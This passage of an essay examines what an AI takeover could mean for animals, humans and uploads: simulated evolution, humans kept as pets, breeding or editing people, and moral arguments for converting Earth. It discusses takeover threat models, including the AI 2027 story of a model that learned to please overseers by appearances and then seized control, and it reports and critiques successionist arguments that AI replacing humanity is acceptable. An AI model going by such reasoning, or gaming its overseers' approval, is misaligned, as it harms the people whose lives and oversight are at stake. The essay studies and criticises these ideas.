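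In the Institute for Futures Studies interview *Humanity*, Jebari says that no known technology could destroy the entire biosphere. A superintelligence that could enclose the Sun would be able to destroy it. Suppose life has 1.8 billion years left and civilisation could add another billion. Civilisation then raises the biosphere's expected lifespan only if it is more than 1.8 times as likely to extend that lifespan as to end it soon. Anyone who thinks that an AI takeover is likely and would leave nothing alive may doubt that civilisation meets this condition.

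An AI could also protect life on Earth from the brightening Sun. Jebari notes that people don't have to last a billion years, because machines could run the shade after they were gone. A Dyson swarm would make this easier, since the AI could gradually narrow the gap it left for sunlight to reach the Earth. But on an ecocentric view that gives no special weight to people, an AI that killed all humans and kept the forests alive would have done well.

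Extending the life of the biosphere also extends any suffering in it. Jebari and Sandberg reply that this objection, taken to its extreme, would favour ending complex life early. A more moderate view, they say, is that people have a duty to help wild animals, which would be another reason for civilisation to continue.

### Mice that exist only as software

The researcher Anders Sandberg once switched off his computer as he left the office and realised he was deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

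*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Nobody can be sure whether software suffers, so Sandberg would assume that an emulated mouse might feel whatever a living mouse feels. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the tail of its emulation. He suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the parts of the brain that produce pain.

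Death is harder to judge by analogy. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it still exist. If a mouse dies in a virtual experiment and researchers restart it from that morning's backup, it loses a few hours of memory. This seems less bad than ordinary death, but any pain in the experiment still happened.

For now, the problem is mostly hypothetical. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports that after years of failure, researchers have only recently begun to succeed in simulating the whole brain of a nematode, which has 302 neurons. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) argues that an accurate insect emulation might well have some form of consciousness, and that emulating insects would be a good way to work out ethical rules before anyone emulates a person. It cites integrated information theory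 in support, although that theory would probably count against consciousness in an insect emulated on an ordinary computer.

### Replaying evolution

A superintelligence might create far more animals in software than have ever lived on Earth. Drescher suggests that it could want to know what other civilisations and their AIs tend to value, because it might one day meet them or hope to cooperate with them through acausal trade. It could find out by simulating the evolution of intelligent life many times.

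Her estimate starts with the 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment. Over 500 million years (1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds), that adds up to about 1.6 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds of activity. At ten million operations per neuron-second, one replay would take 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ operations. Drescher assumes a swarm that performs 10⁴² operations a second, which would finish in about three weeks. At the lower figure of 1.3 × 10⁴¹, the replay would take nearly five months.

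Evolution might go differently each time, so the AI would need many replays to separate the usual results from luck. A million replays would take Drescher's swarm about 50,000 years and the slower swarm about 400,000. Those replays would contain a million times as much animal life as the Earth has had in the past 500 million years.

One of her figures is wrong, but the error doesn't change that comparison. She assumes 10²² animals alive at once, about six times the total in the table above. Each replay copies the Earth, so a smaller number of animals reduces both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

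The computing estimate is less certain because it covers only neurons. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a simulation would have to compute how each mutation changes a growing body and how that body copes with parasites, weather and food. Drescher also considers a simulation at the level of molecules and estimates that one replay would take 30 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap implies a much longer time. If tracking every molecule in one human brain takes nearly 80 swarms, a single swarm would need over 200 million years to track the molecules in every animal's neurons for each simulated second.

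An AI would also look for shortcuts. Bostrom has argued that a simulation of history needs full detail only for the minds the simulator wants to study. An AI interested in the values of civilisations could model the civilisations closely and represent the worms in their soil only statistically. Drescher accepts that such a simulation might contain as little animal experience as the Earth has now, or less. Her high figure applies to an AI that studies the evolution of nervous systems, and even that AI might not need to simulate every nematode.

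Whether these animals would feel anything depends first on whether living ones do. The evidence is stronger for insects than for nematodes. Bumblebees will tolerate an unpleasantly hot feeder if it offers sweeter sugar water, which suggests they weigh one experience against another. Nematodes can learn to avoid a harmless chemical after encountering it alongside something harmful, and repeated harm can make them more sensitive. This is some evidence of pain, but a very simple program can also learn to avoid things.

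Even a tiny estimate of each nematode's capacity for welfare can imply that nematodes together matter far more than humans. Grilo asked the language model Gemini to extrapolate from other animals and got a figure of 6.68 millionths of a human's capacity. At that rate, the nematodes on Earth would together matter as much as 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times the human population. Nobody can easily check how Gemini did the extrapolation.

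To suffer, the simulated animals would also need to be conscious as software. On Seth's view none of them would be, so a million replays would contain no suffering. Functionalists would disagree. Tomasik doubts there is a hidden fact to discover here. In Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he argues that "suffering" isn't a property like mass, and that people have to choose which processes count. An AI might then know everything about how a simulated worm works and still make a different choice from ours.

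Doubts about whether worms can feel don't remove the risk to larger animals. If only vertebrates feel anything, and software can feel, a million full replays would still contain a million times as much vertebrate experience as the Earth has had. Sandberg's painkillers would be difficult to use in these replays, because animals that felt no pain might evolve differently. But the AI could spare the worms and insects by replacing them with statistics, and it would have a selfish reason to do so, because nearly all the computing power would otherwise go on simulating invertebrates. Even if there are 10¹⁵ fish with ten million neurons each, they have only a thousandth of the neurons in Drescher's estimate.

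## Who would be kept as a pet, and on whose terms?

A superintelligence in control of the Earth could decide which people to keep, much as people decide which animals to keep in their homes, farms and zoos. Computer scientists have speculated about this for more than 50 years. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine profile of an early robot, quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as warning that if computers took control, people might never regain it and would survive only as long as the computers allowed. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." The article also quoted him as predicting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

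Others have been more cheerful. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* reports that Shannon, the founder of information theory, imagined a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and interprets this as companionship. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, describes how Steve Wozniak got over his fear of being replaced by computers. Wozniak thought robots would be in charge in a few hundred years, but would know they had to preserve nature and would see humans as part of it. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

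Most animals that humans keep don't live like Wozniak's dog. Farmed land animals outnumber pet dogs and cats by perhaps 30 to one. Rise for Animals, an animal advocacy group, warns in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* that AI is learning from how people treat other animals and might one day apply the same logic to people. An AI would have little use for human meat or wool, but it might want other things from people, and those wants would affect whom it kept and in what form.

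### Six reasons to keep somebody

Most people imagine that a superintelligence would keep humans as pets out of affection. Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023) points out that dogs evolved alongside humans, made humans fond of them, and now receive clothes, toys and advanced surgery. But dogs had thousands of years to win over a species that already looked after its own young. A superintelligence might have no similar habit of care for people to benefit from.

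The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). This would be better than being a pet in at least one way, because a mother usually wants her child to grow up and run its own life.

Affection tends to be for individuals. An AI that was fond of the retired bus driver would want him in particular, and it might upload him because his body was getting old. It might care much less about people it had never dealt with.

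A curious AI would want variety, so it might keep identical twins, people with unusual brain injuries and a few octopuses. It would probably prefer uploads because it could repeat an experiment from the same starting point. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that curiosity would save many people. They argue that an AI could learn about the world without feeling curious, just as chess programs win without feeling determined. If it did value interesting minds, it could probably use our matter to make minds more interesting than ours.

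An AI interested in history would favour people it couldn't recreate, such as those who built it or the last speakers of a language. But it wouldn't need to keep them awake. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might preserve their brains or store them as digital files, which would leave them as paused uploads at best.

An AI trained on human ratings might also pursue approval. It would then favour whoever approved most readily, living or uploaded, and if people were too critical, it could make new beings to approve of it.

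An AI might keep people as insurance for two reasons. If it didn't know what it would want in a million years, it might preserve them in case it later had a use for them, and stored records would be enough for that. If it feared that a stronger power might one day judge how it had treated people, keeping them alive would be safer, because that power might not accept stored records as survival.

An AI that hoped to sell records of humans to aliens would need only one good copy of each person. It would favour whoever buyers wanted most, and it would have little reason to run any of the copies before a sale.

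Of these six reasons, only affection and the second kind of insurance give an AI much reason to keep ordinary people alive and awake.

### Pandas and earwigs

Soares's worry that an AI might replace humanity with a version it preferred applies even to an AI that wanted to preserve people. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page on their book's website, that such an AI's other preferences would influence what it preserved. They mainly expect an AI to end up with strange desires that don't include conservation, but they also think a humanlike wish to conserve nature would be bad for us.

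Their evidence is that people value some species more than others. Many people campaign for pandas, while few noticed the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog before they died out. Some people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about half a million children a year. Screwworm fly larvae eat the flesh of living animals. With good enough technology, people might alter the flies to anaesthetise their victims or lay their eggs in plants.

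An AI might look at people in the same way. It could find some human states of mind as horrible as we find the screwworm's habits, and breed people without them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the examples of editing music or loneliness out of humans. They conclude that an AI would have to care specifically about people leading flourishing lives, because a general wish to preserve things wouldn't protect the parts of us that it disliked.

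A rule can protect species that few people find appealing. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, protects snails and beetles. However, the act excludes insects that the government considers dangerous pests, and the United States spent decades eradicating the screwworm from North America, mainly to protect cattle. An AI's rule for protecting humans might have a similar exception.

The argument is strongest against Wozniak's hope that robots will keep people because people are part of nature. It is weaker against an AI that respects what people want for themselves, because that AI could ask the bus driver whether they would like to change, which nobody does with a screwworm.

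### From wolves to corgis

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* describes an extreme form of selective preservation. By 2035, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth's surface. Among them are bioengineered, human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything.

None of the creatures the AI keeps is a person who was alive before the takeover. The AI keeps them because doing so satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, the earlier system whose values shaped the new world. Agent-4 began as a copy of a model that had learned to do whatever looked good to its human overseers, which may be why it still seeks approval. The creatures provide that approval with no risk that they will object.

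Domestication offers some evidence of how far a keeper can change a species. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in breeding tame foxes, which his colleague Lyudmila Trut later continued. Each year, the researchers tested how young foxes reacted to people and let only about one in twenty males and one in five females breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs, and after 40 years, 70 to 80% did.

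The tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones. More of them had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, although the researchers had selected only for tameness. In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from Canadian fur-farm animals and that some of these traits existed before the experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can quickly change how animals behave towards people, but weaker evidence that selecting for tameness also produces puppyish bodies.

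Breeding ten generations of foxes took about a decade, but ten generations of people would take about 250 years. An AI could wait, or it could edit embryos and finish sooner. Either way, it would make the descendants tamer rather than the people it first kept, although it would decide which of those people had children.

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post about AI breeding humans, imagines the breeding starting subtly, with an AI that nudges certain couples together and offers genetic changes to prevent disease. The post asks whether the result would be bad, since people bred this way might suffer much less than we do, and it notes that dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity. A fairer comparison would be with wolves in the wild, and it is much less obvious that dogs are happier than those wolves.

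Dogs also show that a keeper's affection doesn't prevent harm. Many bulldogs and pugs struggle to breathe because breeders selected for short skulls. In a British survey published in 2010, vets had delivered more than 80% of bulldog litters by caesarean. A corgi's short legs come from an extra copy of a growth gene, and many corgis have a second extra copy that makes the discs in their spines more likely to rupture. Most people who buy these dogs love them, but they pay for the features that cause these problems. An AI that loved a certain look or mood in humans could do the same kind of damage.

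Breeding has limits. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that the genetic changes from domestication are somewhat superficial, so dogs still bite, disobey and resist going to the vet. Domesticated humans might also stay a little wild. Uploads would have less protection, because an AI could change them directly.

### Editing an upload

Belyaev's team had to wait for each fox to grow up to see how it had turned out. An AI could pause the uploaded bus driver, change something and start him again. If it ran him at a thousand times normal speed, it could watch a year of his new life in under nine hours. Running him that fast at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would take about 2.9 megawatts, which is trivial for an AI that controls the Earth. It could then copy the version it preferred as many times as it liked.

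The AI would first need to know which parts of his brain to change. If it found out by trial and error, it might make a thousand copies of him, alter each in a different way and keep one. If uploads are conscious, the other 999 could include many frightened or confused people, whom it would then delete.

An upload has one advantage over a dog: an AI could easily undo its mistakes. If it changed the bus driver for the worse, it could reverse the change in a moment by loading yesterday's file. Breeders find their mistakes very hard to undo. Every purebred Dalmatian used to carry a faulty gene that can cause bladder stones. In 1973 a geneticist crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer to bring back the working gene, but the American Kennel Club didn't accept the resulting line until 2011.

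The AI would have to keep the file, though, and choose to use it. Restoring him would also erase whatever he had experienced since the change, and he might refuse. Suppose the AI removes his loneliness. He stops missing his daughter, and when the AI offers to change him back, he says he has never felt better. His answer doesn't show that the change was good for him, because the change led him to give it. It would be better to ask him beforehand, or to let an unedited copy watch how the edited one lives and then decide.

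A keeper with good intentions could use the same technology to help people. Someone with severe depression might try an edit to their mind for a week. The AI would guarantee to restore the old version unless a person the patient trusted agreed that the patient was better off. This safeguard would depend on the AI, which could edit the trusted person as well.

### Is a kind owner still a master?

The keeper might change or discard the people it keeps, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks being kept would be bad even if the AI always treated people well. He bases his argument in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) on Philip Pettit's republicanism, a theory of freedom unrelated to the US Republican Party.

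On Pettit's theory, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever interferes to follow your interests as you judge them. Someone can therefore dominate you without ever interfering with you. A dog that roams the house freely is still a pet, because it roams only while its owner allows it.

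Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when that was good for them, but he replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask people what they wanted and then do it. He thinks this idea has some merit, but that a government has to do more than listen to its citizens. They must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but people couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

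The AI's designers might also guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that people would still be at its mercy if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, since its idea of our interests might be wrong.

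Sparrow adds what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Even people whom the AI treated well would have a reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. He allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets, but he considers this a threat, not a promise. He thinks that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

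Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good God could interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning but still wants God to exist therefore has to give up one of its premises. Luck gives up the premise that we should want to be completely free.

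He illustrates this with two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that make them decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, even though it dominates people. He says we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right.

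Luck's everyday example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, without claiming that adults are like children.

Luck's decadent humans show that people sometimes need stopping, but not that whoever stops them should be beyond anyone's control. Parents answer to courts, relatives and social workers, and their power shrinks as the child grows up, whereas a singleton would answer to nobody and its power over people could last forever. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

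Sparrow's argument has a different weakness. If the only problem with being a pet is being at somebody's mercy, it is hard to explain why a person with a garden, a family and work they enjoy is better off than a person in a cage, when the same AI could destroy either of them. Pettit's theory allows for such differences because it treats domination as a matter of degree, but Sparrow says little about which ways of keeping humans would be less bad.

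### A cat flap or a fish tank

The two philosophers disagree more about what welfare can justify than about welfare itself. Sparrow accepts that pets can live well but thinks only spectacular benefits could make up for the loss of freedom. Luck would let the AI weigh freedom against the harm the AI could prevent, which means trusting its judgement about both. Sparrow also thinks freedom requires a certain sort of equality between people and their rulers. Luck accepts that people would not be the AI's equals and thinks its motives matter more.

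Neither of them discusses leaving. Jones (2026) makes leaving central in *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture in London, by comparing the lives of different pets. A dog gets excellent care but comes to depend on it. A cat also gets care but can ignore its owner and go out through the flap at night. A fish lives in a world somebody else built and stays healthy only while the system remains benevolent and competent.

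Jones mostly discusses present technology, such as sensors that monitor elderly people at home, but his comparison also applies to superintelligence. A cat flap is valuable only if it leads somewhere, and a singleton would control everywhere people could reach. The AI could still agree to leave some places alone, as people do with nature reserves, but it could end the arrangement at any time.

Uploads would be most like pet fish, because the AI would control the air they seemed to breathe, the speed of their thoughts and the file from which it could restart them. An upload could leave only by moving to a computer that the AI didn't control. Biological humans might at least keep some food, tools and company that didn't depend on the AI from moment to moment.

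Jones also notes that nobody forced the first dogs into domestication. Some wolves lingered near campfires for the warmth and scraps, and a new relationship formed over many generations. People might become pets in the same way, by accepting one convenience after another, without anyone asking whether they agreed to the whole arrangement.

### Could people bring their own pets?

An uploaded owner might want their dog uploaded too. A dog's brain weighs about 70 grams, roughly a twentieth as much as a person's, so by the Wellcome estimate it would take about 16,000 microscope-years to image. Scanning every pet dog and cat would add less than half a percent to the work of scanning every person. If the power needed depends on the number of neurons, running a dog at level 4 would take about 75 watts. The extra scanning and power would give an AI that was willing to upload people little reason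 to refuse their pets.

A good enough scan would copy a dog's habits, fears and memory of its owner. The simulation would also need convincing smells, because dogs recognise people partly by scent, and an uploaded owner who had no scent might seem like a stranger.

The kindest plan might be to wait until the dog is dying before uploading it. Vets often end pets' lives at a planned time, so a vet could preserve the brain while the dog was under anaesthetic and its heart was still beating. This would avoid much of the damage that follows a sudden death.

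An AI might take an easier route and build a virtual dog from the owner's memories and a few videos, but this would only be a simulation, and the real dog would gain nothing from it. A clone would be a living animal, but it would have none of the original dog's memories. It might not even look the same, since the first cloned cat, born in 2001, had a different coat pattern from her genetic donor.

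Once the dog was software, its owner could edit it, if the AI allowed that. Many owners would probably start by removing the fear of fireworks, which seems kind. Some would also remove the dog's distress when they go out. But that distress may come from the same attachment that makes the dog welcome them home.

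## What is the moral case for converting the living world?

A superintelligence could turn the Earth into computronium even if nobody thought it was a good idea. But some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that digital minds should get the universe's resources, or at least that it would be no tragedy if such minds replaced us. Most of these arguments apply mainly to uninhabited space, which contains nearly all the matter and energy within reach. People and animals need to know whether an argument also applies to the Earth, which is a tiny part of the total.

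### More lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom writes that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10¹³ stars and that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ people at once. Every century of delay in colonizing it therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

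Total utilitarianism supplies the premises needed to get from the possibility of happy lives to a duty to create them. It holds that a happy life adds value to the world even if nobody would have missed it, that the value of different lives can be summed, and that we ought to make the total as large as we can. Bostrom points out that someone who values goods other than pleasure, such as friendship, art and noble character, reaches much the same conclusion, provided that these goods add up across people and count equally whenever they occur.

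Many people reject the first premise. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. On a person-affecting view like his, nobody has a complaint if the AI leaves a distant galaxy unused, but the retired bus driver has one if it kills him. A person-affecting utilitarian might still want the AI to expand quickly, but only in a way that included people alive today, who might then live long enough to enjoy the results.

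The strict version of this view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. A weaker version avoids this problem by giving existing people extra weight without ignoring future ones, but any fixed extra weight is small beside 10³⁸ lives.

However, an AI could create nearly all of those lives without touching the Earth, so even a total utilitarian has to ask what converting it would add. If the AI used the sunlight that now reaches the Earth to run people at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, it could support about 59 trillion of them, or more than 7,000 for every human alive. If each person needs a thousand times as much energy, which is easily possible, it could support about seven for every human. If people need the detail of level 5, it could support only six billion, fewer than already live here. The number of lives alone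 may therefore not justify converting the Earth to run minds like ours, though better hardware or simpler minds would change the result.

Total utilitarians also have little reason to hurry. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The same reasoning applies to mass conversion. An AI that waited a century to find out whether its digital people felt anything would lose about one part in 50 million of what it could reach. If waiting had even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a universe full of software with no experiences, the expected gain would be 50 times the loss.

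The living world scores poorly in this kind of accounting because a forest's value depends only on the welfare of the animals in it. If their lives are bad overall, clearing the forest counts as a gain. Ecocentrists would say that this leaves out most of what makes a forest valuable.

### Better lives

A stronger utilitarian case for taking the Earth relies on minds that get more well-being from the same resources. Robert Nozick imagined an extreme example in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. His "utility monster" gains so much more from other people's sacrifices than they lose that the theory seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

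Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the more neutral term "super-beneficiary" and list nine ways in which digital minds could become one. They could copy themselves quickly, live without houses or medicine, and think fast enough to experience thousands of years in one calendar year. They might also feel more pleasure than any human can. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can destroy an animal's chances of breeding, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance.

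Some of the nine are less convincing. If well-being consists of getting what you want, a programmer could create a very well-off being by making its only desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It would be hard to persuade a family to give up its home for such a being. Some theories of well-being also don't count desires that seem unreasonable.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect a digital mind to become much cheaper to run than a human body. That isn't certain for uploads, since even a level-4 upload might use about 29 times as much power as a living body. A mind designed from scratch might need much less, because it could leave out functions that awareness may not require. Much of the human cortex processes detailed images, for example, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

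Humans could lose out even to digital minds that are no happier than they are. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If so, anyone distributing scarce energy would have a strong reason to favour the digital minds. Once these minds exist, person-affecting views no longer put humans first, because the digital minds are people with interests too. Simple utilitarian reasoning implies that humans should hand over everything and die out as soon as they stop being useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this as a reason not to create such minds in the first place.

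The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals who get more from resources than any human can, but then counts the number of digital minds as one way to become one. A billion digital clerks with ordinary lives are not super-beneficiaries in that sense, and none of them has a stronger claim to resources than an ordinary human.

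This matters because of what philosophers call the separateness of persons. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a whole society like one person. The bus driver might reasonably accept a painful operation for ten more healthy years, because he gets both the pain and the benefit. If an AI takes him apart to run a thousand cheerful clerks, he gets only the loss, and the clerks would have lost nothing if the AI had never created them. The case is much harder if a single super-beneficiary already exists and would die without his share of the energy, because its loss might be greater than his.

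Most ethical views outside utilitarianism would still let him refuse, because they treat giving away your own resources as generous and taking somebody else's as theft. But Shulman and Bostrom show that people could lose nearly everything without anyone stealing from them. If a government pays every citizen the same basic income and digital citizens can double their numbers overnight, the payments will soon fall below what a human needs to buy food. The digital citizens would also have nearly all the votes, so they could change property law democratically.

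### An AI told to do the right thing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers giving an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right, in the hope that it would be better at ethics than we are. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses one risk of this in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Suppose the AI discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, which says an action is right only if no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then convert everything within reach into hedonium. Since simulating existing human brains is an inefficient way to produce pleasure, Bostrom expects that "a likely consequence is that we all die".

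A weaker instruction, telling the AI to do what people want as long as it is morally permissible, would be no safer if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. That theory permits only the best action, so the AI would have to make hedonium under either instruction. Many other moral theories leave plenty of room for what people want. They allow you, for example, to keep a garden that you could have sold to help strangers.

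Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants and let the AI turn the other galaxies into hedonium. He admits this means not always putting morality first, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Häggström disagrees. The other galaxies will be full of hedonium whichever option Bostrom chooses, so he is deciding only what happens in the Milky Way. If he chooses the preserve, the Milky Way might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. If the theory is true, that choice would be far worse than every other wrong ever done on Earth. Pointing to the pleasure elsewhere is like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he doesn't think anyone can call it moral on those terms.

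He seems right about what the theory implies, and his reasoning also applies to a preserve the size of the Earth. Even though the Earth uses only a small share of resources, the theory would not justify sparing it if those resources could do more good elsewhere. An AI certain of hedonistic utilitarianism is therefore more dangerous to us than the AI that Greenblatt hopes for, which would give up a billionth of its resources for people it barely cared about.

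An AI that wasn't sure, and that took seriously the possibility that killing people is wrong whatever the benefits, might give up a very small amount of hedonium to avoid what could be a terrible crime. But philosophers disagree about how to weigh one moral theory against another. Shulman and Bostrom note that on some methods, the enormous value at stake would lead an AI to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if it thought this was probably a mistake. They find it more plausible that an AI should set something aside for existing humans.

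Häggström also imagines a discovery that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, so an AI that maximised this total would try to exterminate everything that could feel. People report being mostly happy, but he suggests that evolution may have given us false beliefs about this.

Critics of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, often object that it would require anyone who could destroy the world to do so. In *The World Destruction Argument*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if that produced more total well-being. Anyone who rejects the negative theory because it could require mass killing therefore has a reason to reject the traditional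 theory too.

The argument may be wrong to assume that pleasure is all that matters. A commenter on Häggström's post called it tiresome that so much academic philosophy assumes the highest good is a nice feeling. That complaint is quite persuasive when applied to hedonium, because a galaxy of it might contain no friendships and no one who remembers the day before.

### Worthy successors

Some people would be content for AIs to replace humanity because they think the AIs would be better or more interesting than we are. Moravec, who cheerfully predicted that robots would displace us, is one of them. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The best known is Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, who says there is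 nothing sacred about humans. He compares making AI to having children, and says few parents would want a button that switched off a child who did the wrong thing. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor". Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who criticises these ideas, thinks few people hold them but that those people are very influential.

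Sutton's comparison of AI to children fails on the most important point, because parents expect their children to outlive them, not to kill them. Parents can't switch a child off, but they can call the police if the child threatens them.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a significantly better world if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including much better lives than ours. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources.

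Shiller's argument depends heavily on how small the loss would be. It might be fairly small if everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably, although many people would find that a miserable prospect. It can't be small if the AI kills eight billion people who want to live. So the argument might justify a voluntary handover, but it doesn't support a takeover. Even for a voluntary handover, we would need a reason to give the new creatures this planet when they could live around other stars.

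Two other arguments for creating artificial minds allow humans to live alongside them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making humanlike artificial beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because lives like ours would continue after we died. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that caring only about humans and other earthly creatures may be objectionable in the same way as a person's selfishness.

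The moral case also depends on whether the successor would be worth having. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) contrasts a galaxy of curious robots who squabble about politics and build monuments with one full of paperclips and no consciousness. He would accept AIs as successors more readily if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. He doesn't expect humans to join them by merging with machines, and he uses chess as an example. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

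He is uneasy even about good successors. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably have hopes and dreams, but he bets that even people who welcome AI successors would want humanity to fight back. He doesn't think this is prejudice, just as it wouldn't be racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He argues that rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that aliens willing to violate them are less superior than they believe.

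Yudkowsky and Soares care about minds of every kind and think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on their book's website, they argue that rushing to build one would probably fill the universe with things not worth caring about. An AI might have no feelings and no wish to create anything that has them. Soares tells a story in which such an AI burns all life on Earth, and then the children of alien civilisations, to fill galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are very complex because the puppets never say the same thing twice, but nobody watches them.

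This is a serious problem for anyone who would welcome any AI successor. It doesn't refute Faggella or Shiller, who want successors with particular qualities. But they would need to check for those qualities before handing anything over, and nobody can yet check whether a machine is conscious.

### Backups

According to the safety argument, people should become software because biological bodies are fragile. A single disaster could destroy a civilisation that lives on one planet. Uploads don't need air, crops or a mild climate, and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Bostrom, points out that once an upload exists, each further copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. Suppose an AI keeps copies of everyone around ten different stars, and each site has an independent 1% chance of destruction in any century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century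 is one in 10²⁰.

That figure assumes that the disasters are independent. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that the singleton will decide to delete everyone, the extra copies don't reduce that risk, because the same AI controls every site.

The argument is also not a reason to destroy the original. An AI that wanted to protect people could offer to scan them when they were dying, and leave them alone until then. The Earth would be a useful backup, since a software fault that ruined every upload wouldn't affect people with bodies. And if uploads turned out not to be conscious, the people on Earth would be the only conscious people left. Someone who cared mainly about safety would therefore want to keep the biosphere and put the copies somewhere else.

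### How bad would the extinction be?

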